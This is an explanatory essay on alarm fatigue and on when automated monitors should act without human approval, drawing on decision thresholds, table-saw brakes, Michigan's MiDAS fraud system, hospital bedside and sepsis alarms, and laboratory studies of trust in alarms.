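# Alarm fatigue and the reluctance to let AI monitors act on their own

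## What an alert is worth, and what it means to let a monitor act

A monitor is a device or program that watches a process and flags events that look dangerous. Hospitals attach monitors to patients, carmakers build them into vehicles, and companies use them to watch their networks and, more recently, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. How to respond to a flag is a separate decision from how to detect the danger. The same monitor can sound an alarm and leave the response to whoever hears it, propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, or brake, block, shock or pause immediately, in which case people find out afterward.

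Authority to act is permission for a monitor to intervene without first asking a person. Organizations often withhold it even where the monitor would be faster. The people who must respond instead may develop alarm fatigue, which means that after many alarms that needed no action, they respond to the next one more slowly or weakly, or ignore it. Before two trains collided in Washington, DC in June 2009, the train control system had been sending dispatchers about 8,000 alerts a week about faulty track circuits. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that so many alarms would have desensitized the dispatchers.

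Whether a monitor should be allowed to act depends largely on how often its alerts are right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Simple arithmetic helps a lot in estimating both.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

An event is either dangerous or safe, and the monitor either raises an alert or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. If the event is dangerous, an alert is a hit and no alert is a miss. If the event is safe, an alert is a false alarm, or false positive, and no alert is a correct rejection.

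Most detectors compute a level of suspicion and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. Engineers can easily move the threshold, but this only trades missed dangers for false alarms, or the reverse. Reducing both requires a detector that better separates danger from safety, which is hard to build. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe tested two thresholds with student pilots, who steered a simulated aircraft while a traffic display warned them of planes on course to pass too close. In one set-up, 46 of 80 passing aircraft were real conflicts. With a neutral threshold, the alert caught 36 of the conflicts (78 percent) and gave false alarms for 10 of the 34 harmless aircraft (29 percent). With a lower threshold, it caught 42 conflicts (91 percent) but gave 16 false alarms (47 percent).

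Wickens and Colcombe note that designers usually choose the low threshold because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. In the experiment, where more than half of the aircraft were conflicts, the low threshold led to six fewer misses and six more false alarms. That looks like a fair exchange, but hardly any real monitor watches for events that common.

Take a monitor that examines 10,000 events a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its sensitivity, the share of dangerous events that it flags, is 95 percent. Its false positive rate, the share of safe events that it flags, is 1 percent. An average day looks like this:

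| | Dangerous events | Safe events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.5 hits | 99.9 false alarms | 109.4 |
| Silence | 0.5 misses | 9,890.1 correct rejections | 9,890.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The monitor classifies 99 percent of events correctly, but only 9.5 of its 109.4 alerts are true, so its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is about 9 percent. The share of safe events that set off an alert (1 percent) is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false (91 percent). The two differ so much because the base rate, the share of examined events that are dangerous, is low. With 999 safe events for every dangerous one, even a small error rate on the safe ones produces far more false alerts than true ones.

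Better sensitivity barely improves precision, which would still be only 9.1 percent if a monitor caught all 10 dangerous events. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises precision to about 49 percent, as does a tenfold rise in the base rate. The pilots' traffic alert at its neutral setting was right 78 percent of the time when it sounded. If there were one conflict per thousand aircraft, the same detector would be right about once in 380 alerts.

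### When acting beats doing nothing

Low precision sounds like a decisive reason to keep a monitor away from the controls. It isn't, because the costs matter as much as the odds. Let p be the probability that a flagged event is dangerous, H the harm that intervention would prevent, and C the cost of a false intervention, meaning an automatic action taken on a false positive. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × H. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Acting is the better choice when

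p × H > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + H).

If a needless intervention does as much harm (C) as a justified one prevents (H), the monitor should act only when danger is more likely than not. If H is ten times C, it should act when the probability of danger is above 9 percent, and if H is a hundred times C, above 1 percent. In the worked example, acting on all 109 alerts a day is better than ignoring them once H is more than about 10.5 times C, even though some 100 of the interventions would be needless.

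The computer scientist Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived the threshold for software that offers help unasked. He gave each of the four outcomes a value and plotted the expected values of acting and not acting against the probability that the user wants help. The threshold is where the two lines cross. Physicians had the same rule earlier, for deciding whether to treat a patient who might be ill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one.

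H is the harm that the action averts, which may be less than the harm threatened. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* has a table that assigns a harm of 95 to an untreated disease, 15 to a treated one, 5 to a needless treatment and 0 to leaving a healthy person alone. Treating the disease therefore averts 80, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6 percent. The rule also requires the probability and the outcomes to be independent of each other, as Djulbegovic and colleagues point out. If "dangerous" already means "would have ended in injury", discounting H by the chance of injury counts that chance twice.

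A table saw with a skin-sensing brake has a very small C. The saw passes a small electrical signal through its blade, and a hand touching the blade changes the current. Commissioner Robert Adler of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission explained in a statement on the technology that a block of aluminum then jams into the blade and stops it in under five milliseconds, so the user gets a small cut and keeps the finger. Nobody could answer a prompt in that time. Wet wood, nails and staples can also set off the brake. According to *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule*, in the construction trade magazine ENR, an activation ruins a blade worth $50 to $200 and uses up a cartridge worth $100 to $150, so C is at most $350. For H, the National Consumers League's *Table saw safety* gives the commission's estimate that a saw injury requiring hospitalization costs society more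 than $500,000. The threshold is then about 0.07 percent, or one chance in 1,400 that the thing touching the blade is a hand. The league campaigned for the brake, but even if H were a tenth of the estimate, the threshold would still be under 1 percent.

The Power Tool Institute, a trade group that opposed mandatory brakes, argued in *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that the brake would make saws much more expensive and would fire more than once a year, each time requiring a new blade and cartridge. The rule above leaves out the higher price of the saw, because it covers only the decision to fire a brake that is already installed. In August 2025, after years of argument over prices and patents, the commission withdrew its proposal to require such brakes. Saws with the brake also have a manual bypass for cutting wet lumber, which lets the owner suspend the monitor's authority to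 fire the brake on jobs where false alarms are likely.

Stopping a railway costs more than replacing a saw blade, so the balance between needless stops and prevented damage is closer. *A Framework for Evaluating Earthquake Early Warning for an Infrastructure Network* (2021) combines the track map of the San Francisco area's commuter rail system with 1,000 simulated years of earthquakes. In the simulation, all trains brake whenever shaking above 40 gal, about 4 percent of the pull of gravity, reaches or is expected to reach any part of the track. Damage to track begins at about 120 gal. The low threshold stops the system about once a year, and 78 percent of the stops are precautionary, meaning that the ground shakes but nowhere hard enough to do damage. With the remaining 22 percent as p, stopping is worthwhile if the loss it prevents is more than about 3.5 times the cost of a needless stop.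 The simulation assumes perfect sensors and typical shaking for each earthquake, so the percentages would differ on a real railway. *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy* (Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues, 2019) had already made the general point that users who can tolerate false alerts do best with a threshold well below the level of shaking that causes damage.

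Michigan let a machine act on its own where C was very large. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment office used a computer system, MiDAS, to find people guilty of benefit fraud with no human decision. The penalty was 400 percent of the disputed amount, and the state could collect from wages and tax refunds. Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* reports that some of the accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. The state later reviewed the cases and reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer alone had made, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

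So p was about 15 percent. If H is the disputed benefits and C is only the penalty, C is four times H and the threshold is roughly 80 percent. The true threshold was higher, because this C leaves out the bankruptcies and because the state could have recovered the money a few weeks later, after a person had looked at the file. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but had not intended fraud. MiDAS was better at detecting overpayment than fraud, yet the state attached the penalty for fraud to its alerts. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the people falsely accused (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024).

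The office did not bear C, at least at first. Charette reports that the new findings and fines increased its funds from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. An organization that collects the gains while others bear the harm from its errors will set its threshold too low.

Fear of blame, by contrast, raises the precision a monitor needs before it is allowed to act. Djulbegovic and colleagues extend the medical rule with a weight for decision-makers who mind the harm of a treatment more than the harm of the disease. Here, that weight multiplies C. If H is 100 times C, the bar is 1 percent, and the monitor from the worked example clears it with a precision of 8.7 percent. A manager whose fear of blame multiplies C by ten would raise the bar to 9.1 percent, and the same monitor would fail.

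### Asking a person

An organization can also have a monitor ask before it acts. Horvitz tested his ideas on LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated how likely the user was to want the calendar open. It did nothing when the probability was low, opened the calendar when it was high, and asked the user when it was in between. A needless question annoys the user less than a needless action, but when the user does want the action, asking first is slightly less useful than just doing it, so the program needs two thresholds instead of one. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes the same structure in medicine, where the physician withholds treatment below one probability, treats without testing above another, and orders a test in between.

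For a monitor, asking has three costs. The reviewer's time is one, and it adds up: at five minutes each, 109 alerts take nine hours a day. Delay is another, since a real danger goes on doing harm while the question waits. And the reviewer makes mistakes, dismissing some real dangers and approving some needless interventions. Call the time r, the harm from delay d, the share of real dangers that the reviewer dismisses m, and the share of false alarms on which the reviewer orders an intervention w. The expected cost of asking is then

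r + p × (d + m × H) + (1 − p) × w × C.

As an invented example, suppose H is 100, C is 20, r is 1 and d is 10, and the reviewer is wrong a tenth of the time in each direction. At the worked example's precision of 8.7 percent, the average loss is 8.7 from ignoring an alert, 18.3 from acting on it and 4.6 from asking. Asking has the lowest average loss for any p between about 4 and 45 percent. If the harm from delay, d, is instead 80, as it might be when a car is approaching a pedestrian, the average loss from asking rises to 10.6, which is worse than ignoring the alert. Asking is then not the best policy at any p, so the choice is again between acting and not acting.

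A tenth is an optimistic guess for the reviewer's errors. In Michigan, MiDAS referred another 22,589 suspected frauds to an investigator, and the state later reversed 44 percent of those findings, compared with 85 percent of the findings MiDAS made alone. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap does not measure how much the investigators helped. In earlier partial results from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) for cases with some staff involvement, 72 percent of the reversals stemmed from quarterly wage figures that the agency had averaged. A reviewer who works from the same faulty record as the machine will tend to repeat its errors.

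Reviewers may also stop looking for errors. Charette cites an automated system that rated disability claims for the US Veterans Administration and set benefits significantly higher than a human rater would have. Staff overrode 2 percent of its 1.4 million ratings.

### A ladder from advice to action

Engineers have long divided the ground between a silent machine and an independent one more finely. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on steering underwater vehicles from a distance, set out ten levels of automation. In the form that later work usually gives them, the computer:

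1. offers no help, and the person decides and does everything;
2. lists all the options;
3. narrows the list to a few;
4. recommends one;
5. carries out its recommendation if the person approves;
6. carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time;
7. acts, then tells the person;
8. acts, and tells the person only if asked;
9. acts, and tells the person only if its own program calls for that;
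10. decides and acts with no regard to the person.

A monitor first has authority to act at level 6. A person can stop the action at either level 5 or level 6, but if the reviewer doesn't respond, only a level 6 monitor intervenes. The choice between an approval button (level 5) and a veto button (level 6) therefore matters a lot for an organization whose reviewers often fail to respond.

An ordinary alarm is hard to place at a single level of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A heart monitor that only beeps is highly automated in the first two stages and hardly at all in the last. The paper's criteria for choosing a level include the automation's reliability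 and the severity of its consequences, which roughly correspond to p, C and H in the threshold rule.

Designers can vary the action as well as the level. Horvitz advised designers of uncertain systems to prefer "doing less" and doing it correctly. For example, when LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week. If a monitor pauses a process instead of shutting it down, C falls, and so does the threshold for acting alone, as long as the pause still prevents most of the harm.

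### Where alarm fatigue comes in

Alarm fatigue counts against asking a reviewer, because a tired reviewer dismisses more real dangers, which raises m, and takes longer over the rest, which raises d. The fatigue comes from nonactionable alarms, which call for no intervention and include both false positives and true alarms about harmless events. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on calmly while it is silent.

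In the invented example, the loss per alert was 4.6 when the monitor asked and 8.7 when it was ignored. If fatigue raises m from 10 percent to about 57 percent, asking is no better than ignoring the monitor, and the organization might as well switch it off. The organization still has no reason to let the monitor act alone, because the loss would then be 18.3 per alert. It needs a better detector, or a higher threshold that produces fewer alerts.

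When C is 5 instead of 20, asking fresh reviewers is still better than automatic action, with a loss of 3.2 per alert against 4.6. But if reviewers miss 30 percent of real dangers, the loss from asking them rises to 4.9, and automatic action is better. Fatigue therefore strengthens the case for letting a monitor act on its own much more when a false intervention does little harm than when it does a lot.

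Reluctance to let a monitor act is distinct from alarm fatigue, though fatigue can cause it when staff who have learned to distrust an alarm refuse to give the same detector control. It can also come from a high C, the law, or a manager's fear of being held responsible for what a machine did, and may then apply even to a monitor that rarely sounds. In August 2015, Michigan took the power to make fraud findings away from its computer and gave it to trained staff because tens of thousands of findings had been wrong. Most of those cases had no reviewer who could have developed alarm fatigue.

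## Bedside monitors in hospitals

A bedside monitor reads a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen through electrodes and sensors, and beeps or displays a message when a reading crosses a limit. Unlike Michigan's computer, which acted on findings nobody checked, it cannot treat the patient. Any response has to come from a nurse, who usually has other patients and may be in another room.

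### How many alarms, and how many are false

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013 for *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. That month, 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms, or about 53 for each hour a patient spent on a monitor. Most were silent text messages, because the hospital reserved sounds for alarms it considered clinically important. There were still 187 audible alarms per bed per day, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

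Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the audible alarms, covering six abnormal heart rhythms, against the full recordings and judged 88.8 percent to be false. One patient produced 5,725 of these alarms, but even if all of those were false, about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms were too.

| Alarm | What the monitor looks for | Alarms | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | chaotic waves with no distinct beats | 158 | 32% |
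| Asystole | no heartbeat for 5 to 6 seconds | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | six or more beats in a row from the lower chambers, at 100 a minute or faster | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause | no heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | six or more beats from the lower chambers, at 50 to 100 a minute | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | three or more beats from the lower chambers, at 50 a minute or slower | 1,260 | 97% |

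Overall, 11 percent of alarms were correct, but the rate varied widely by type. The alarm for ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes, was right about two times in three. The alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm was right one time in twenty and sounded 28 times as often, although patients tolerate that rhythm well and guidelines advise against treating it. The two alarms also make different sounds, so a nurse who knows the sounds can respond much better than one who treats every alarm alike.

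Many of the alarms came from default limits that nobody had adjusted. The hospital's monitors sounded when a patient's heart rate went above 130. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, and an average heart rate of 130 to 135. The monitor produced 15,433 alarms for the high rate and 15,296 for the atrial fibrillation, which the staff already knew about. This patient averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have stopped most of them by raising the limit to 150 and turning the atrial fibrillation alarm into a silent message.

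Heartbeats too small for the software to count caused more false alarms than loose or dried-out electrodes did. Only 9 percent of the false alarms came with a poor signal. The monitors had seven leads, each showing the heart's electrical activity from a different angle, so a beat that is barely visible in one lead may be clear in another. In 91 percent of the false asystole alarms, the researchers could see heartbeats in at least one lead. The patient with 5,725 alarms had small beats in six leads and normal ones in the seventh.

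The software misses small beats partly by design. A US standard requires monitors to ignore waves under 0.15 millivolts, so that they don't count the faint electrical activity of a stopped heart as a beat. Some manufacturers set the cutoff higher, such as at 0.5 millivolts, which makes a monitor less likely to miss a real arrest but more likely to give a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots faced the same trade-off with a low alarm threshold, but the base rate is far lower for cardiac arrests.

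Other alarms were true but needed no response. Guidelines recommend treating ventricular tachycardia in hospital only if it causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds. Of the 168 true alarms for it, 12 were for episodes that lasted that long. These figures exclude one patient whose implanted device automatically ended each of 334 episodes.

Making the monitor wait 30 seconds before sounding would have removed 93 percent of these alarms, but it would also have alerted nurses half a minute later in each of the 12 long episodes, all of which were life-threatening. Drew and colleagues considered a 10-second delay more reasonable, and it would have removed 85 percent.

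### Do nurses slow down?

Until 2015, there was little direct evidence that hospital staff respond more slowly to an alarm after many useless (nonactionable) ones. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, tested this at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They put up to six cameras in each room and filmed 40 children and 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was with the child, they timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window or door, and counted the nonactionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

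| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | 0–29 | 30–79 | 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: alarms timed | 70 | 122 | 27 |
| Intensive care: modeled response (minutes) | 2.8 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Intensive care: observed median (minutes) | 1.6 | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| Ward: alarms timed | 159 | 211 | 58 |
| Ward: modeled response (minutes) | 7.7 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| Ward: observed median (minutes) | 9.8 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
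| Ward: minutes until 75% had a response | 17.8 | 22.4 | 57.6 |

The modeled times, which come from a statistical model fitted to the observed ones, rise steadily in both places. On the ward, however, half of the alarms in the busiest group got a response within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the quietest group. The modeled time went up because a quarter of the alarms in the busiest group waited almost an hour or longer. Nurses seem to have decided that certain alarms could wait, rather than slowing down in general, though with 58 alarms it is hard to be sure.

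The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for differences between nurses or between patients. A child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be sicker than other children or differ in age, and the nurse may be busier. The team had also deliberately approached nurses whose patients were in the top quarter for alarms. The researchers therefore found that slower responses went along with more nonactionable alarms, but could not establish that the alarms were the cause. The nurses also knew they were being filmed, and four said they had responded faster because of it.

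The same group then filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours on one unit of the hospital. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about one in 235, and the median response time was 10.4 minutes. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, puts the average response to actionable alarms at under one minute. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* gives 1.2 minutes for alarms that signaled a lethal heart rhythm, compared with 10.4 for the rest. Christopher Bonafide, the lead author, told HealthDay that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter.

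Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* quotes a commentary by Azizeh Sowan and Charles Reed, two nursing researchers in San Antonio, who were not reassured by the response times and called them "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital.

### Fatigue or triage

Nurses who respond slowly to alarms that need no action may be using their time sensibly. If they are sorting alarms well, they should be slow only for the unimportant ones, whereas fatigue should also slow their response to urgent ones.

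Most of the evidence on urgent alarms suggests that nurses sort them, responding to some sooner than others. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed the rooms of ten premature babies in a Dutch intensive care unit for 2,369 hours. The monitors classed every alarm in the study as critical, but nurses who were out of the room came within 90 seconds only 26 percent of the time. They were more likely to come for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and when an alarm lasted longer. They were also quicker to respond to unstable babies than to chronically ill ones. The typical low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds, so a nurse who glanced at her handheld device and waited a moment would often find the problem had gone away.

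*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), a larger and more recent study, also found that staff responded more slowly when alarms were more frequent. It covered 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity alarms in 132. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the time for high-severity alarms, while an extra 4.8 added a second for low-severity ones. The two busier departments had about 120 alarms an hour. By these figures, doubling that rate would add about one second for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity ones. These times are not comparable with those from Philadelphia, because confirming an alarm is easier than walking to a patient.

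Nurses in the second Philadelphia study also showed signs of fatigue. They responded a little more slowly with each hour of their shift, which is hard to explain as good judgment about the alarms. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded faster than their colleagues, perhaps because experienced nurses have stopped paying attention or have learned which alarms to ignore.

The study also can't rule out rare disasters. Slow responses did not endanger any of the 100 children, but there were only 50 actionable alarms, so the true rate of harmful delays could still be as high as 6 percent. The definition of "actionable" may also partly explain the fast response times for those alarms. In the first study, an alarm counted as actionable mainly if it led to an intervention or a consultation at the bedside. If a nurse arrives after the problem has passed, there may be nothing left to do,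 so the alarm is more likely to count as nonactionable.

Sorting alarms by severity fails when a serious problem sets off only a minor one. In a Boston Globe investigation, Kowalczyk (2011) described the death of an elderly man at Massachusetts General Hospital in January 2010. The crisis alarm on his monitor was off, and investigators did not say why. Lower-level alarms warned of his falling heart rate for about 20 minutes before his heart stopped. None of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing these alarms, and staff told state investigators that constant alarms had desensitized them.

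I would therefore treat the two explanations as parts of one process.

 Nurses learn from thousands of harmless alarms which ones they can leave, and this saves time until one of those turns out to matter.

### Counting the deaths

The most widely quoted figure for the harm is 566 deaths, from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of reported problems with medical devices. The Joint Commission, the main organization that accredits US hospitals, has given two different periods for these deaths. Its alert *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) dates them from January 2005 to June 2010, five and a half years, but its press release for the alert (2013) gives the period as four years.

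The count of more than 500 deaths probably covers four years. AAMI's *Clinical Alarms* (2011), the report of a conference that the FDA helped to convene, gives that period, and Maria Cvach's 2012 review *Monitor alarm fatigue* gives the years as 2005 through 2008. Kowalczyk, working with ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical technology, found 216 deaths in the FDA's database from January 2005 to June 2010. The Joint Commission seems to have attached the dates of this smaller count to the larger one.

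The longer period has fewer deaths, so the two searches must have used different criteria. Both probably miss many cases because hospitals underreport them. The Joint Commission also received 98 reports, including 80 deaths, from January 2009 to June 2012. It warned against using them to judge frequency or trends because most reporting was voluntary.

Many of these deaths had little to do with alarm fatigue. In 40 of the 216 cases that Kowalczyk reviewed, no alarm sounded, usually because staff had not programmed the monitor properly or turned it on. In 25, staff had silenced the alarm, by accident or on purpose. In nearly 100, the manufacturer could not work out what went wrong. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory classified 35 alarm-related deaths in the state from June 2004 through December 2010. In 14 of them, nobody had connected the equipment, in six the response to an alarm was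 inadequate, and in four staff had silenced an alarm.

In the reports, hospitals and manufacturers blame each other. Hospitals almost always first reported that the monitor had failed to sound. In 49 cases, the manufacturer checked the monitor's internal record and found that the monitor had worked. Manufacturers almost always concluded that the staff were at fault, and found a malfunction or design flaw in only eight cases.

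Roger Mark, who ran a physiology laboratory at MIT, told Kowalczyk that manufacturers make monitors so sensitive because a missed event can lead to a lawsuit against them, but if the monitor beeps and the nurse doesn't look, "that's the nurse's fault." False alarms take up nurses' time and disturb patients' sleep, but cost the manufacturer almost nothing. In Michigan, too, the organization that set the threshold did not suffer the consequences of false positives.

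### The accreditation rule and the remedies

The Joint Commission made alarm safety a national goal in 2004 and dropped it the next year because it believed hospitals had largely solved the problem. It brought the goal back in 2014. The current rule took effect in January 2026 and appears in its *National Performance Goals* chapter (2025). According to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025), that chapter replaced the National Patient Safety Goals without adding any requirements.

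The rule requires a hospital to identify its most important alarms, considering the risk to patients and whether an alarm adds needless noise. The hospital must then have written policies on suitable alarm settings, how staff monitor and respond to alarms, and who may change an alarm's limits or switch it off. The rule sets no maximum number of alarms and no deadline for responding.

Hospitals can reduce alarms by adjusting limits to the patient, delaying the sound, turning minor alarms into silent messages, or taking patients off monitors they don't need. After the San Francisco study, the hospital silenced the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which Drew and colleagues expected to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. Delays are attractive because many alarms stop by themselves. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, an improvement project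 for newborns, 94 percent of oxygen alarms were low priority, and two-thirds of those ended without anyone silencing them. An earlier analysis that Drew and colleagues cite found that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could cut alarms by 70 percent, but it used stored data and so could not measure how the delay would affect patients.

There is much less evidence that fewer alarms make patients safer. Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center set wider alarm limits and longer delays on an orthopedic unit in 2008, and AAMI reports that emergency rescues and transfers to intensive care fell. But the hospital introduced a new patient surveillance system at the same time, so the alarm changes may not have caused the improvement. In a randomized trial by Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2018), *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, staff on some hospital units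 used their daily safety meetings to discuss the patients with the most alarms. Alarms fell for those patients, but the units as a whole did not have significantly fewer alarms than the comparison units.

The Swedish results also suggest that reducing the number of alarms would do little to speed up responses to urgent ones, which staff already confirm within seconds. It would mainly speed up responses to minor alarms, like those that preceded the death at Massachusetts General.

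### Sepsis alerts, and why they don't start treatment

Hospitals also use alerts that predict conditions such as sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics can save the patient's life. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that repeatedly calculates a sepsis risk score from each patient's record and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

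Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the threshold they studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, giving it a sensitivity of 33 percent and a precision of 12 percent. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it flagged had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors.

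If the hospital had let the model order antibiotics itself, at most those 183 patients would have benefited, while 6,128 patients without sepsis would also have received the drugs, or about 33 for each patient helped. Some of the 6,128 may have needed antibiotics for another infection, but the ratio is still far worse than the precision suggests. Automatic action should be judged by how often the model is right about patients whom the doctors have missed.

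Epic overhauled the model in 2022. STAT News reported in October of that year that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Relying on such orders makes a model look better than it is, because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Epic also advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures therefore don't apply to the new version, and because each hospital's model may differ somewhat, good results at one hospital don't guarantee good results at another.

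Even a precise sepsis alert would leave much for a doctor to decide. The right antibiotic depends on the likely infection and the patient's allergies, and the fluids that help many patients with sepsis can harm one with a failing heart. Sepsis also usually develops over hours, so waiting a few minutes for a doctor's review adds little harm. In ventricular fibrillation, a delay of a few minutes can be fatal, so some devices treat it automatically.

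Hospitals once came close to tying treatment directly to an alarm. Drew and colleagues recount that coronary care units had standing orders for nurses to give intravenous drugs when a monitor showed certain patterns of premature heartbeats, such as five or more in a minute. Doctors believed that these beats led to fatal rhythms. In 1989, a large trial found that more patients died on drugs that suppressed irregular rhythms than on a placebo. The monitors had often detected the beats correctly, but treating the beats did harm. In the threshold rule, H, the harm that intervention prevents, was below zero, so even a perfect detector would not have justified acting. The San Francisco monitors still logged 854,901 alarms for premature beats in a month, all silent by default except those for short runs of three to five beats.

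An alert that only prompts staff can still save lives. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of sepsis alerts with about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The alerts used a score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and nurses who received one were to assess the patient and notify a doctor. After statistical adjustment, the risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower with the alerts.

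## Laboratory experiments on trust in alarms

The Philadelphia researchers could not tell whether useless alarms slowed the nurses down or whether something else, such as a sicker child, caused both the alarms and the delays. In a laboratory, the experimenter controls how often an alarm is wrong and whether it gives false alarms or misses real problems, then compares how similar people respond to different alarms. The participants are usually students doing two or three tasks at once on a computer, so any time they spend on an alarm leaves less for the other tasks.

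### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, argued in papers from 2001 and 2004 that trust in an alarm has two separate parts, compliance when it sounds and reliance while it is silent. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) restates the reasoning that people who hear an alarm need to know how often alarms are right (precision), while people who hear nothing need to know how often silence is right (negative predictive value).

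The two figures can differ widely. In the earlier example, the monitor that examined 10,000 events a day was right in about 9 percent of its alerts and 99.995 percent of the cases where it stayed silent. Someone who knew this would doubt every alert but trust the monitor when it was silent.

Meyer therefore predicted that false alarms would weaken only compliance and that misses would weaken only reliance. If that is correct, lowering the alarm threshold to avoid misses will make people slower to answer alarms but still let them concentrate on other work when no alarm is sounding. If false alarms also weaken reliance, people will keep checking for themselves, and the monitor will save them much less attention.

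### A test with four groups of students

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the prediction on 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge in the lower half of the screen. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. The student had to add up two indicators, compare the sum with a target, and press a key if the sum was outside an allowed range. The target and range changed every 30 seconds. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 scored trials.

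One group had no help. The others had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure:

- The perfect aid caught all 40 failures and gave no false alarms.
- The aid prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also spoke on 32 of the 40 normal trials.
- The aid prone to misses gave no false alarms but caught only 8 of the 40 failures.

Both faulty aids were right on 60 percent of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect. Dixon and colleagues measured detection with d', a score for how well someone tells failures from normal readings. A score of zero means guessing, and each extra unit means that failures and normal readings are one standard deviation further apart in the person's perception.

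| | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of failures (d') | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Agreed with true alerts | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with false alerts | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with mistaken silence | – | – | – | 5% |
| Seconds to respond after a true alert | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

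As Meyer predicted, students with the miss-prone aid answered its alerts as fast as those with the perfect aid but relied on it much less when it was silent. They watched the gauge themselves and caught 95 percent of the failures the aid missed.

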